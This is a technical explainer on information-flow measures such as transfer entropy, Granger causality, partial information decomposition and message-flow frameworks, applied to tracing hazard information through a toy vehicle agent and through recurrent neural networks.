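With natural logarithms in both formulas, GC = 2T. The earlier drop in error variance from 4 to 1 therefore corresponds to a transfer entropy of exactly 1 bit. The equality also holds for the conditional versions. According to *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010), nonlinear extensions of Granger causality add nothing for Gaussian data, because the two linear regressions already capture the whole difference in entropy.

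For roughly Gaussian recordings, regression is usually more practical because transfer entropy is harder to estimate directly from samples. But Wibral and colleagues note that the variables must be *jointly* Gaussian, so checking each one separately is not enough. Some units fail even the separate check. For example, most features of a sparse autoencoder are exactly zero at any given moment, which would not happen if they were Gaussian.

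The Gaussian formula also shows that the trouble with A and B is not peculiar to exact bits. Suppose that Y_t = aY_{t−1} + bX_{t−1} + noise, and that the term bX_{t−1} has three times the variance of the noise. Let ρ be the correlation between X_{t−1} and Y_{t−1}. Someone who knows Y_{t−1} already knows a fraction ρ² of the variance of X_{t−1}, so only the rest can improve the prediction:

T(X→Y) = ½ log₂[1 + 3(1 − ρ²)].

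The result is 1 bit when ρ = 0, 0.33 bits when ρ = 0.9 and 0.04 bits when ρ = 0.99, although the connection strength b is the same throughout. A unit that follows its source closely can therefore appear almost independent of it. After step 2, A and B have a correlation of 1, which is the extreme case. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) analyses how correlation reduces both measures.

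### Directed information

The information theorist James Massey defined directed information in 1990. It is especially useful for communication channels with feedback, where the receiver's output can affect what the sender transmits next. Over n steps it is

DI(X→Y) = Σ_{t=1}^{n} I(X₁, …, X_t; Y_t | Y₁, …, Y_{t−1}).

Each term measures how much the source's history improves the prediction of the target at one step. The terms resemble transfer entropies, but they use the complete history from step 1 and include the source's present value, X_t. Transfer entropy usually assumes that the relations between the series stay the same over time, whereas directed information adds up the terms from each step, even if those relations change. Directed information therefore suits agents whose episodes have a definite beginning and end.

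The terms from A to B over ten steps are 0, then 1, then eight zeros, which sum to 1 bit. The total from B to A is 0.

Including the source's present value can make directed information positive even when the source does not influence the target. Units A and D both store H at step 1, and neither acts on the other. But A₁ and D₁ predict each other perfectly, so the directed information is 1 bit in each direction. A delayed version ends the source's history at X_{t−1} and gives 0 in both directions. This version is the right one for a recurrent layer in which all units update at once from the previous values.

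Massey and his son Peter later showed that the mutual information between two complete series equals the directed information one way plus the delayed directed information the other way. For A and B, this gives 1 = 1 + 0. Mutual information has no direction, and directed information divides it between the two directions.

### Measuring what a unit keeps

None of these measures covers the period after the hazard information has arrived. Active information storage does. It is the information that a unit's own past gives about its next value:

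AIS(Y) = I(past of Y; Y_t).

A is always 0 before the episode, so its storage at step 1 is 0 bits. At step 2, its past and present values both equal H. Each has an entropy of 1 bit, as does the pair, so AIS(A) = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. It stays at 1 bit through step 10.

*Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (Lizier and Prokopenko, 2008) splits the uncertainty of a unit's next value into the unit's active storage plus the transfer from each source, conditioned on the sources already counted. In a network with randomness, some uncertainty also remains unexplained. B's 1 bit of uncertainty at step 2 is all transfer from A, and from step 3 on it is all storage.

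In that last result, B retains nothing, and its storage is 1 bit only because its copies of A repeat. Wibral and colleagues acknowledge that their measure counts any recurring information as storage, even if the information left the unit and came back. In a transformer, positive storage may mean only that attention heads keep retrieving the same text.

Active storage also does not show what a unit is storing. E holds a coin toss unrelated to the hazard, but its active storage is 1 bit from step 2, the same as A's. By step 3, all six units have an active storage of 1 bit.

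### Bringing in other units

A pair of units may look connected because of a third. Conditional transfer entropy adds the past of other units, Z, to what the observer already knows:

T(X→Y|Z) = I(Y_t; past of X | past of Y, past of Z).

Transfer entropy conditioned on a set of variables Z is also called causation entropy. Lizier and Prokopenko call it complete transfer entropy when Z contains all the target's other causal sources. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) derives exact values for a Gaussian process on several small networks. On branching trees, transfer entropy without suitable conditioning implies many links that do not exist, while causation entropy is positive only for the real ones.

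In the toy vehicle, conditioning on A correctly removes the apparent transfer from D to B. At step 2, T(D→B) is 1 bit because D holds the same value as A, and T(D→B|A) is 0. But T(A→B|D) is also 0, so conditioning on D hides the real connection from A to B.

The units E and F raise the opposite problem, because G recovers H only from the two together. At step 2, G's own past is always 0 and can be left out. Any two of the bits E₁, F₁ and G₂ are independent of each other, and any two determine the third. Each bit therefore has an entropy of 1 bit, each pair has 2 bits, and all three together also have 2 bits. Without F, the transfer entropy is

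T(E→G) = Ent(G₂) + Ent(E₁) − Ent(G₂,E₁) = 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits.

With F, it is

T(E→G|F) = Ent(G₂,F₁) + Ent(E₁,F₁) − Ent(G₂,E₁,F₁) − Ent(F₁) = 2 + 2 − 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

Swapping E and F gives the same two results. Wibral and colleagues compare such cases to cryptography, where neither the encrypted message nor the key reveals anything about the original text, but together they reveal all of it.

Conditional Granger causality does not detect this connection even with F included. E and F are each uncorrelated with G, so a linear regression gives both a weight of zero and the error variance stays at ¼. To detect the connection, the regression would need a term for the product of E and F.

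In a large network, conditioning on every other unit takes far too much data. Wibral and colleagues describe methods that build the set Z by adding one source at a time, according to the strength or statistical significance of its transfer entropy. Such a search would go wrong at G. If it considered every unit, it would pick A or D, since each equals H at step 1 and therefore has a transfer entropy of 1 bit to G at step 2, although neither is connected to G. After that, E and F would add nothing. If the researcher used the wiring to limit the search to E and F, neither would have a transfer entropy above zero on its own, so the search would stop without adding either.

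Testing sources in pairs would find them, but the number of tests grows quickly. In a fully connected layer of 128 units, each target has 8,001 possible pairs of sources, so the layer would need 1,024,128 tests. Pairwise tests would still miss information spread over three units.

### Does transfer entropy measure flow?

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2016), in *Information Flows?*, argued that transfer entropy does not measure the flow of information. They define flow from X to Y as information now in Y that was caused solely by X's past. In their first example, X is a fresh coin toss at each step and Y_t = X_{t−1} xor Y_{t−1}. The transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit, which seems to attribute Y_t entirely to X, but that bit comes from the pasts of X and Y together. X's past alone gives 0 bits about Y_t, and Y's past gives 1 bit once X's past is known, so there is as much reason to attribute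 Y_t to Y's past as to X's. The three conclude that transfer entropy overstates the flow from X.

They also considered a target that is the xor of two other series, as G is when the coin tosses are fresh. Each source has a transfer entropy of zero, which understates its influence. Conditioning on the other source raises each transfer entropy to 1 bit, so the target seems to receive 2 bits when it can hold only one.

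James and colleagues attribute both errors to the belief that conditioning on a third variable only removes its influence, when conditioning can also create dependence. They write that directed information has the same flaw because it is essentially a sum of transfer entropies. They also object to network diagrams that draw one arrow per pair of units, since no pair in the XOR example is dependent.

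The critique's arithmetic is correct, and it matters for hazard tracing because a map of pairwise transfer entropies would leave out both of G's real sources. But the critique is mainly about interpretation, and it accepts transfer entropy as a measure of how much one series reduces uncertainty about another. Wibral and colleagues had published part of the answer a year earlier. They described transfer that only a joint analysis reveals, and recommended using the plain and conditional versions together because each can reveal what the other does not. On this view, the problem is analysing pairs, because no quantity computed from one source and one target could reveal E.

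James himself later took a similar position. James, Masante Ayala and colleagues (2018), in *Modes of Information Flow*, attribute the failures to analysts who treat flow as a single thing, rather than to the measures. They distinguish three kinds:

- Intrinsic flow is predictive information that X's past has and Y's past cannot supply. Its measure is the smallest value that I(past of X; Y_t | Ȳ) can take when Ȳ is any scrambled or simplified version of Y's past.
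- Shared flow is what the pasts of X and Y both reveal about Y_t. It equals I(past of X; Y_t) minus the intrinsic flow.
- Synergistic flow appears only when the two pasts are combined. It equals the transfer entropy minus the intrinsic flow.

For A and B, the 1 bit at step 2 is intrinsic, and from step 3 onward there is 1 bit of shared flow. Shared flow is therefore present while transfer entropy is zero and B still depends on A. But it is equally large from D to B, so it cannot identify the real source. The split also detects no flow between E and G unless the analyst adds F to the conditioning variable, which correctly gives 1 bit of synergistic flow. James and colleagues recommend using transfer entropy to test whether flow is present and the intrinsic quantity to measure its strength, because tests based on the intrinsic quantity produce more false positives.

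### Prediction and cause

Another answer to the critique is that transfer entropy measures prediction, which is different from causal effect. Lizier and Prokopenko drew this distinction eight years before the critique. Predictive transfer is how much knowing the source's state helps to predict the target. Causal effect is how much changing the source's state would alter the target. To quantify causal effect they adopt a measure by Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani, here called causal information flow. It replaces ordinary conditional probabilities with interventional ones:

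Flow(X→Y | do(S)) = Σ p(s) p(x|do(s)) p(y|do(x),do(s)) log₂ [p(y|do(x),do(s)) / Σ_x′ p(x′|do(s)) p(y|do(x′),do(s))].

The outer sum runs over all values of s, x and y. S contains the target's other direct causes, which the experimenter also sets, so that only the direct effect of X remains. In the toy vehicle the two measures disagree often, as this table in bits shows:

| Source and target | Connected? | Transfer entropy, step 2 | Transfer entropy, steps 3 to 10 | Causal information flow, steps 2 to 10 |
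|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D to B | no | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A to G | no | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| E to G | yes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| F to G | yes | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Causal information flow matches the wiring in every row, but it still has the same flaw, as the 2016 critique conjectured. The flows from E to G and from F to G are 1 bit each, so the total is again 2 bits, although G holds only 1 bit.

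Lizier and Prokopenko compared the measures on a cellular automaton, a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that update based on their own state and their two neighbours' states. They used rule 54, which produces a regular background with small patterns called gliders moving across it. From each cell to its right-hand neighbour, plain transfer entropy averaged 0.080 bits, complete transfer entropy 0.193 bits and causal information flow 0.523 bits.

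Much of the gap between transfer entropy and causal flow comes from the background, where cells repeat a short cycle. There, 16 steps of a cell's own history predict its next state almost perfectly, so transfer entropy is near zero. But changing a neighbour would still change the cell, so causal flow is high. Transfer entropy was clearly higher at the gliders than in the background, while causal flow was not. In an agent, transfer entropy would likewise highlight new information as it moves, and causal flow would also include the influences that maintain existing information.

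Shortening the history from 16 states to one raised the complete transfer entropy to 0.521 bits, almost equal to the causal flow. Lizier and Prokopenko conclude that an analyst who cannot intervene should condition on the target's other causes and on only those past states of the target that directly affect its next one. B has no such past states, because it never reads its own value. Leaving out B's past gives I(A_{t−1}; B_t), which equals the causal flow of 1 bit at every step from 2 to 10. For D, conditioning on B's real source, A, gives 0. Someone who knows a network's wiring can therefore run two calculations on the same recordings, one with the target's full history to find when new information arrives and one with only its real inputs to estimate the continuing dependence.

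This works only if the recordings contain enough variation. If every recorded episode included a hazard, A would hold the same value in all of them, and no calculation could show that B depends on it.

### Separating shared from joint information

Conditioning hid A when D was known and revealed E when F was known. Partial information decomposition explains why. It splits what two sources, X₁ and X₂, reveal about a target Y into four parts that cannot be negative: redundant information R, which either source supplies; unique information U₁ and U₂, which only one of them supplies; and synergistic information S, which requires both. The parts must satisfy

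I(Y; X₁,X₂) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S,

I(Y; X₁) = R + U₁,

I(Y; X₂) = R + U₂.

Subtracting the third equation from the first gives I(Y; X₁|X₂) = U₁ + S. Conditioning on a source removes the redundant part and adds the synergistic part. If X₂ is the target's own past, this quantity is the transfer entropy, so transfer entropy mixes unique and synergistic information.

For A and D as sources of B₂, all three left-hand sides equal 1 bit, and the only solution is R = 1 with the rest zero. For E and F as sources of G₂, the left-hand sides equal 1, 0 and 0 bits, and the only solution is S = 1. With this decomposition, an analyst would know to treat A and D as duplicates and to examine E and F together.

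Most cases are less clear-cut, because three equations cannot determine four unknowns. Suppose a unit turns on only if two independent coin tosses both come up 1. Each toss alone gives 0.31 bits about the unit, and both together give 0.81. The equations allow any redundancy from 0 to 0.31 bits, with the synergy always 0.19 bits higher. Choosing among these values requires a further definition, and researchers have proposed several that give different results.

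Pakman, Nejatbakhsh and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the Unique Information of Continuous Variables*, use a definition of unique information from decision theory. The unique information of X₁ about Y is the smallest value of I(Y; X₁|X₂) over all joint distributions that preserve each source's relation to the target. In the coin example, the two tosses always agree in one such distribution, so neither source has unique information. The redundancy is 0.31 bits and the synergy is 0.50 bits. Positive redundancy may seem odd for independent tosses, which is one reason the choice of definition is disputed.

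Finding the minimum is difficult in general, so Pakman and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate it for continuous variables. They tested the method on a simple model neuron with two correlated inputs. The input with the larger weight supplied all the unique information, while redundancy and synergy both peaked when the weights were equal. Comparing the joint information with the sum of the individual amounts would have hidden this, because it gives only the difference between synergy and redundancy.

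In the original scheme, the number of parts rises steeply with the number of sources, from 4 for two sources to 18 for three, 166 for four and 7,579 for five. The theory also becomes less secure as sources are added. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) shows that such decompositions generally cannot satisfy all the core properties of classical information theory at once. The method is practical for a few units that the wiring already connects to the same target, but a researcher has to narrow a large network down to those units by other means.

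## Measures that follow one named piece of information

Pairwise transfer entropy misses E and F, and it also does not show what the transferred information is about. Suppose the toy vehicle had a seventh unit, K, that copied E one step late. At step 2 the transfer entropy from E to K would be 1 bit, the same as from A to B, even though A passes on the hazard bit and E only a coin toss. In a trained agent, most of the information passed between units is probably about other things, such as position, grammar or the step number.

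To follow only the hazard, a researcher has to include a label for it in the calculation. *An information-theoretic quantification of the content of communication between brain regions* introduces Feature-specific Information Transfer, which keeps the logic of transfer entropy but counts only information about a chosen feature. Roughly, it is the information about the feature that the sender's past shares with the receiver's present and that the receiver's past lacked. With H as the feature, it is 1 bit from A to B at step 2 and 0 from E to K. However, it is also 1 bit from D to B, and 0 from E to G because E alone reveals nothing about H. The label excludes information unrelated to the hazard, but the measure still compares only two units at a time.

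### A message in a graph

In *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020) modeled the whole network as nodes that send transmissions to each other along edges at discrete time steps. They had neuroscience experiments in mind, but the model also covers artificial networks. Each node computes its transmissions from what it has just received, plus any randomness of its own. A node's memory counts as a transmission to itself. The message, M, is whatever variable the experimenter wants to follow, such as a hazard label.

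Many networks contain loops, so a message can return to a node it has already visited. The framework unrolls the graph in time to keep the order of events clear. It copies every node for each time step, and every edge runs from one step to the next. Unit A becomes A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, and the edge from A₁ to A₂ carries the information A keeps from step 1 to step 2.

This model requires nodes at the first step to have independent sources of randomness, but E and F in the toy vehicle share a coin toss. The vehicle therefore needs two additions at step 0, a sensor that reads H and a separate source that tosses the coin. The sensor sends H to A, D and F, and the source sends its bit to E and F. After that, seven edges connect the units: A to A, A to B, D to D, E to E, E to G, F to F and F to G.

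### When an edge carries the message

Venkatesh and colleagues wanted a definition of information flow that met one requirement: if no edge carries information about the message at some step, no edge should carry any later, because the information would have nowhere to come back from. They tested several definitions by looking for counterexamples.

A definition that counts an edge as carrying the message only if its transmission has positive mutual information with M can lose track of the message. In a vehicle that has only E, F and G, neither E nor F alone reveals anything about H at step 1, so the message seems to have vanished, yet G holds it at step 2.

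Conditioning on one other edge solves this case, since F reveals H to anyone who knows E. But it fails if F mixes H with two coin tosses that arrive on separate edges. Conditioning on all the other edges also fails, because in the complete vehicle, anyone who knows every other transmission already has H from A, so E and F add nothing.

The final definition therefore allows any subset. Let X_e be the transmission on edge e, and let X_S be the transmissions on a set S of other edges at the same step. Edge e carries information about M if there is some S, possibly empty, for which

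I(M; X_e | X_S) > 0.

The empty set is enough for the edge from A to B. For the edge from E to G, S must contain a transmission from F and exclude those from A and D.

This definition has the desired property that if no edge carries information about M at one step, none does at the next. The information about M in all the transmissions at one step equals a sum of terms of this form, with each edge conditioned on the edges already counted. If every term is zero, the transmissions together contain no information about M. The next transmissions depend only on the current ones and on fresh randomness, so they contain none either.

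### The unbroken path

The framework's main result is that if a node's output depends on the message, then at least one path leads to that node from the nodes where the message entered, and every edge on that path carries information about the message. In the vehicle, one such path runs from the sensor through F to G. Another runs from the sensor to A, along A's memory until step 9, and then through B to the brake.

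The result is harder to prove than it looks, because information can seem to start at a node that never received it. The edge into E carries only a coin toss, which gives no information about H even when combined with the other transmissions at that step. The edge out of E does carry information about H, because the coin toss can now be combined with F. Venkatesh and colleagues call such a node an orphan. Because orphans prevented them from tracing the message back one node at a time, they argued by contradiction, supposing that no complete path existed. A boundary must then separate the entry nodes from the output, with no edge crossing it that carries the message. Working forward from the boundary, they showed that every node beyond it, including the output, is independent of M.

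E counts as carrying hazard information, even though the hazard never affected it, because E and F have the same statistical relation to H. Any measure that uses only the recordings from one step has to treat them alike. In a later paper, *How else can we define Information Flow in Neural Circuits?*, Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover explored three alternative definitions and noted that their original choice relied on observational measures at a single instant.

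The guarantee depends on recording every transmission. If E is missing from the data, F looks like noise and the path to G disappears. The guarantee also assumes that the message enters only at the start. If the vehicle saw the spill again at step 6, the units receiving that view would also count as entry points, and the number of possible paths would grow. In a language agent whose context still states the hazard, every later token could be an entry point.

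If spills occur only in the loading bay in the chosen episodes, a unit that represents location will appear to carry information about the hazard. Venkatesh and colleagues recommend making messages independent of each other where the experiment allows it. For the vehicle, that means placing spills equally often in every aisle.

### What the framework finds in the toy vehicle

The original definition gives only a yes or no for each edge. Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, adapted it to artificial networks, where a neuron sends the same activity along all its outgoing connections. They therefore measured flow for each unit V, as the largest value that any subset S of the units in its layer produces:

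Flow_M(V) = max_S I(M; X_V | X_S).

From step 2 onward, the toy vehicle gives these values in bits.

| Unit | Information about H on its own | Message flow | On a path from sensor to brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | yes |
| B | 1 | 1 | yes, at step 10 |
| D | 1 | 1 | no |
| E | 0 | 1 | no |
| F | 0 | 1 | no |
| G | 1 | 1 | no |

The measure detects E and F, which is the main reason to use it. But it gives the same value to all six units, including D, which nothing reads. The values add up to 6 bits although the hazard is a single bit, so they are not shares of a total. Venkatesh and colleagues had already pointed out that their kind of flow does not obey a conservation law.

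The last column comes from a second stage, a search that starts at an output and works backward along edges that carry the message. From the brake, it reaches B, then A, then the sensor. It never reaches D, because D sends its bit only to itself. But in a trained recurrent layer, D would normally have some connection to B, perhaps a very weak one, and the search would include D. The 2021 paper proposes a heuristic, which is to multiply a unit's flow by the size of each outgoing weight. This would give a low value to a weak connection from D to B, but not to a strong connection into a unit whose output nothing uses.

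The paper uses a unit like D, whose outgoing weights are all zero, to show that a large flow does not imply any effect on the output. It also gives an example of the opposite error, in which a unit matters but carries no flow. In a vehicle, such a unit could be a switch that turns the brakes off during maintenance and is set independently of any hazard. The switch carries no information about H, even in combination with the other units, so a search for hazard information would miss it. Yet removing it would change whether the hazard leads to braking. Because both errors are possible, the team tested the measure by pruning connections and comparing the results with the measured flows.

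The number of subsets is another obstacle. A network of N nodes has up to N² edges, counting those from a node to itself, and so up to 2^(N²) sets of edges. Venkatesh and colleagues consider a complete search impractical beyond about five or six nodes, unless many of the possible edges are absent. The toy vehicle's six units could have 36 edges, which form about 69 billion sets, but its seven real edges form only 128 sets. For a fully connected layer of 128 units, the version that measures units instead of edges would still require testing 2^127 sets for each unit. A researcher can test small sets first and stop at the first positive result, but must test every set to show that a unit carries none of the information.

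In *Information Flows Reveal Computational Mechanisms of RNNs in Contextual Decision-making*, Mahon and Venkatesh apply the measure to a recurrent network trained on a task in which the context determines how to decide.

### The case against Granger-based tools

Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover object that Granger causality, transfer entropy and directed information do not take into account the message being sent. In their example, a known communication scheme, Alice sends Bob a number over a noisy channel, and Bob returns an estimate over a noiseless one. Alice then sends the error in that estimate over the noisy channel, and Bob uses what he receives to update his estimate.

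Suppose the number is 10 and Bob first receives 12. Alice sends a correction of −2, which noise changes to −6. At round i, Bob adds 1/i of what he receives, so that the noise averages out. This is round 2, so he adds half of −6 to 12 and gets 9. Alice's next correction is therefore 1.

An observer can predict that correction exactly. Alice answered Bob's earlier estimate of 12 with −2, so her number is 10, and her correction to his new estimate of 9 must be 1. Because Bob's past makes Alice's transmissions perfectly predictable, the Granger causality from Bob to Alice is infinite. The Granger causality from Alice to Bob is finite, because fresh noise always affects Bob's next estimate. Someone comparing the two figures would conclude that Bob is informing Alice, although the number travels from Alice to Bob.

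The framework gives a more sensible account when the message is the number. After the first round, Alice's corrections consist of averaged noise and reveal nothing about the number by themselves, but combined with Bob's current estimate they determine it exactly. The flow in Alice's transmissions therefore starts high and falls as Bob's estimates improve, while the flow in Bob's rises. Alice's transmissions also add information about the number that Bob's earlier estimates lacked, whereas Bob's estimates add nothing to what Alice has already sent.

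The example shows that a particular message need not travel in the direction of stronger prediction. This is not evidence that Granger causality has miscalculated, since Bob's replies do influence what Alice sends. A hazard detector and a planning unit that exchange signals could behave the same way, so comparing the two directions is not a reliable way to identify the sender.

Venkatesh and colleagues also complain that these tools reduce two time series to a single number and so cannot show how flow changes from step to step. This is less serious for artificial agents, because a researcher can rerun an agent thousands of times and calculate transfer entropy separately at each step, as in the toy example. Running more episodes does not solve the problem of the missing message.

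### Split information in agents that learned to remember

Units like E and F matter mainly if real networks split information in this way. *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks* (Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2022) reports such splits in small agents produced by simulated evolution. The agents had eight memory nodes and had to repeat each bit of a random stream after one, three, five, seven and eight steps. Of 250 evolutionary runs, 100 produced a perfect agent built from logic gates.

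For each output, the team searched all 255 non-empty sets of memory nodes for the smallest one that predicted it. In two agents, a single node was enough for every output. In a third, one output required two nodes, neither of which carried any information about it alone, and in a fourth, one output required three. The pair delayed a bit by scrambling it with the next one and unscrambling it a step later. Logic gates make this kind of encoding easy, so it may be more or less common in networks trained by gradient descent. Still, nobody designed these agents to hide information, and a search of single nodes would have missed the information stored across several nodes.

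A second task is closer to hazard avoidance. The agent had to catch or avoid falling blocks depending on their size and direction of movement. In the last quarter of each fall, the memory nodes of the simplest successful agent encoded which way to move but no longer encoded the block's size. The agent had apparently settled on a response and stopped storing the information that led to it. An agent that has changed its route because of a spill may likewise remember the new route without remembering the spill. A trace that uses only the label "hazard present" would then end early, even though the agent still acts safely.

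One remedy is to follow a second message, the eventual action. The framework of Venkatesh and colleagues allows a message to be defined at the output, but it does not guarantee a path to the output from every earlier unit that predicts the action. An early unit may predict the action only because it shares a source with the units that cause it.

### Relays between input and output

Hintze and Adami use both labels at once. They look for units whose information connects the input to the output, so that facts the network holds but never uses should not count. They divide the hidden units into a candidate set Y_R and the rest, Y₀. With X_in as the input label and X_out as the network's answer, the relay information is

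I_R = I(X_in; X_out; Y_R | Y₀).

The expression with two semicolons is the information that all three variables share. It can be written as a difference:

I_R = I(X_in; X_out | Y₀) − I(X_in; X_out | Y₀, Y_R).

The first term measures the dependence between input and output that remains once the units in Y₀ are known. The second measures what remains once the candidate units are known too. Their difference is the part of the dependence that the candidates account for.

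Testing every division of N units would take 2^N calculations. Hintze and Adami instead start with all units in Y_R and try removing each one in turn. They permanently move the least informative unit to Y₀, then repeat until one unit is left in Y_R. The order of removal ranks the units from least to most important. This procedure is greedy, meaning that it makes the best choice at each stage without looking further ahead.

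If a vehicle's only memory units are A and E, and its output is whether it brakes, the relay information with both units in Y_R is 1 bit. Removing E leaves it at 1 bit and removing A reduces it to 0, so the method correctly ranks A first. If D is also present, the method cannot distinguish A from D, because their recordings are identical. Once either is in Y₀, the formula conditions on it and the relay information of the remaining units falls to zero. Hintze and Adami acknowledge that duplicated information can mislead the greedy search. They suggest following several branches then, but did not pursue this because they expected duplicated sets to be uncommon.

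The method was tested on handwritten-digit classifiers with 20 hidden neurons. As a control, one classifier was assembled from ten small networks, each with two hidden neurons and trained to recognise a single digit. The correct relays were therefore known in advance, and the method found them. For 20 neurons, the greedy search needs 210 calculations, compared with more than a million for a full search, which reduced the running time from about 24 hours to 30 seconds. Fewer than 0.9% of the possible sets held at least as much information as the sets it found.

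Hintze and Adami then set groups of neurons to zero, which they call a knockout. In a regression that accounted for group size, relay information explained at least 75% of the variation in damage in the control network, and at least 45% in a network trained in the ordinary way. Ordinary training had spread the information about each digit over many neurons. The method is therefore less reliable for the kind of network people use in practice.

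To estimate entropies from a limited number of images, they also reduced each neuron's activity to two values. This can discard information. For example, a neuron's values of −1, −0.2, 0.2 and 1 might encode both whether an object is bright and whether it is large. Splitting these values at zero would keep only the brightness.

### Relays that move

A digit recogniser has no memory, so these tests did not show whether the method works over time. *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations* (Hintze, Najam and Schossau, 2025) extended the method to plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs (gated recurrent units, which, like LSTMs, control what they overwrite). Each network had 12 recurrent nodes. In one task, the network had to store whether each of three sensors had deviated upward or downward. In the other, it received input about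 a moving block and later output the block's size, direction and brightness.

The networks had to answer after a delay filled with blank inputs. As with a hazard bit, they had to retain the facts after the input stopped showing them. Each task had six training conditions, one for each fixed delay from one to five steps and one with a random delay from that range. The team trained 20 networks of each kind per condition, all to at least 98% accuracy.

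For each remembered fact, the team ranked the nodes by relay information and knocked out sets of them, from the largest set to the smallest. Removing the nodes identified for one fact generally damaged the report of that fact more than reports of the other two. The other reports were also damaged because many nodes held information about several facts and each fact was spread over several nodes. Knocking out large sets disrupted everything. An overseer could therefore use the method to identify nodes important for a hazard, but switching them off would probably damage other memories too.

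Hintze and colleagues tested whether information stayed where it was first stored. They presented the three sensor readings at steps 4, 7 and 10 and tracked them through step 15. In LSTMs and GRUs, each reading settled in particular nodes after about three steps and stayed there. In plain recurrent networks trained on a fixed delay, the readings moved from node to node. They moved much less in plain networks trained on random delays, so the movement depended on the training as well as the design.

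Hintze and colleagues suggest that this drift helps explain why plain networks do worse over long delays. But the drifting networks still answered correctly at the delay they had trained on, so information can move between nodes without being lost. Repeating the relay calculation at each step shows which nodes hold the information, but not which node passed it to which. To trace those transfers, a researcher needs the wiring and a directed measure between successive steps.

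The evidence comes from simple tasks, which Hintze and colleagues chose deliberately, and they acknowledge that very large networks may pose a problem. For the knockout tests, they measured relays only after all the input had arrived, to avoid having to account for calculations still in progress. An agent rarely has such a pause, since every action brings a new observation. Hintze and colleagues also note that the method would not suit a network that keeps a running total of its inputs, unless it has to give a final classification. An agent that acts throughout an episode has no single output to use as X_out, so a researcher would have to choose one later decision, such as whether to brake at step 10.

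### Information from outside the agent

A unit can also appear to retain information that the input keeps supplying. Suppose the toy vehicle's camera showed the spill at every step. A would still equal H throughout, but both A's past and the camera would supply that bit. In a partial information decomposition, the 1 bit would be redundant, and we could not tell from the recordings which source A relied on.

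Researchers have simulated both extremes, using 100 recurrent networks of three neurons for each. In the first group, each network generated a rhythm and drove its environment without receiving any input. In the second, random networks passively received the same rhythms from outside. The two groups had similar amounts of predictive information, which is the information a network's present activity provides about the next state of the environment, even though the rhythm originated inside the network only in the first group.

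To separate the influence of the network's past activity from that of the environment's past state, the researchers used partial information decomposition with these as the two sources. They repeated the calculation at every moment, using 500 trials from each simulation. The true source was visible only briefly at the start, because once the network and its environment had synchronised, either could supply the same information. Averaging over the whole run hid this early difference.

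They then evolved 100 networks for a memory task. Each network received a number for 5 time units and nothing for the next 10, then had to judge whether a second number was larger or smaller than the first. The second number always differed from the first by one, so storing the first automatically gave information about the second. They also gave the same inputs to 100 random networks, which could not do the task. While the first number was present, the random networks held as much information about the second as the evolved ones did, and all of this information came from the input.

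The trained and random networks differed only in the gap. Both still held the information at its start, but by its end the random networks had largely lost it and the trained ones had kept it. A search for hazard carriers can use the same two checks. An untrained copy of the agent shows how much hazard information the inputs alone produce, and readings taken late in a period when the agent cannot see the hazard show what it retains.

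The amount of predictive information also depended on the environment. When the second number could take any of nine values, the trained networks held much less information about it but performed the task as well as before. A lower reading in a new setting therefore does not necessarily mean that an agent's memory is worse.

In these simulations, influence ran only one way at a time, either from the network to its environment or from the environment to the network. An agent that moves, like those in the T-maze, changes what it will see next, so its past activity and its surroundings depend on each other. The researchers left extending their method to such loops for future work.

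## Estimation errors, changing dynamics and sampling rate

All the figures for the toy vehicle so far come from exact probabilities. Nobody knows these probabilities for a trained agent, so a researcher has to estimate them from a limited number of recordings. The estimates can show influence between unrelated units or miss influence that exists. More recordings of the same kind reduce some of these errors, but they won't remove errors caused by mixing steps that behave differently or by recording too rarely.

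### How much history to include

A researcher must first choose how many past values of each unit to use. If a source acts on a target after ten steps, a source history of five steps misses the effect. A target history that is too short inflates the measure.

A long history avoids both errors but needs far more data. For example, if the states of two units are independent fair coin tosses at every step, the true transfer entropy is zero. With five past values of each unit, the target has 32 possible histories and the two units together have 1,024. In a recording of 1,000 steps, each of the target's histories occurs about 31 times, which is enough to show that the next toss is unpredictable. But each joint history occurs only about once, and a history that occurs once seems to determine the next toss because only one recorded toss follows it. The transfer entropy calculated directly from these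 counts averages about 0.6 bits.

Researchers often choose how many past values to include with a statistical criterion, such as Akaike's, that balances prediction accuracy against the number of parameters. Pelle, Piermaria and colleagues (2026), in *On the virtues and limitations of Granger-causal brain connectivity estimate*, applied such a criterion to simulated signals from connected brain regions, and it selected between 9 and 15 past values. Sampling the signals more finely added no information but required more past values to cover the same delay. Agents pose the same problem, because reaching back to the hazard takes many more past values with one reading per token than with one per turn.

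### The dispute over Granger estimates

History length was also central to a dispute about Granger causality in neuroscience. In a 2015 doctoral thesis, *Fundamental problems in Granger causality analysis of neuroscience data*, Stokes argued that the usual way of computing conditional Granger causality gives estimates that are either badly biased or very uncertain. Stokes and the thesis adviser, Patrick Purdon, published the critique in a journal in 2017.

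The usual method for estimating X's influence on Y fits two regressions separately, a full one that includes X's past and a restricted one that uses only Y's past. If X does influence Y, Y's past contains traces of X's earlier values, so the restricted regression may need an unlimited history to predict Y as well as possible, even when the full regression needs only a step or two. Using a short history makes the restricted regression predict worse than it should, which inflates the estimated influence of X, while using a long one adds so many coefficients that the estimate becomes erratic. When Stokes split Granger causality by frequency, some estimates were negative, although the measure cannot be negative by definition.

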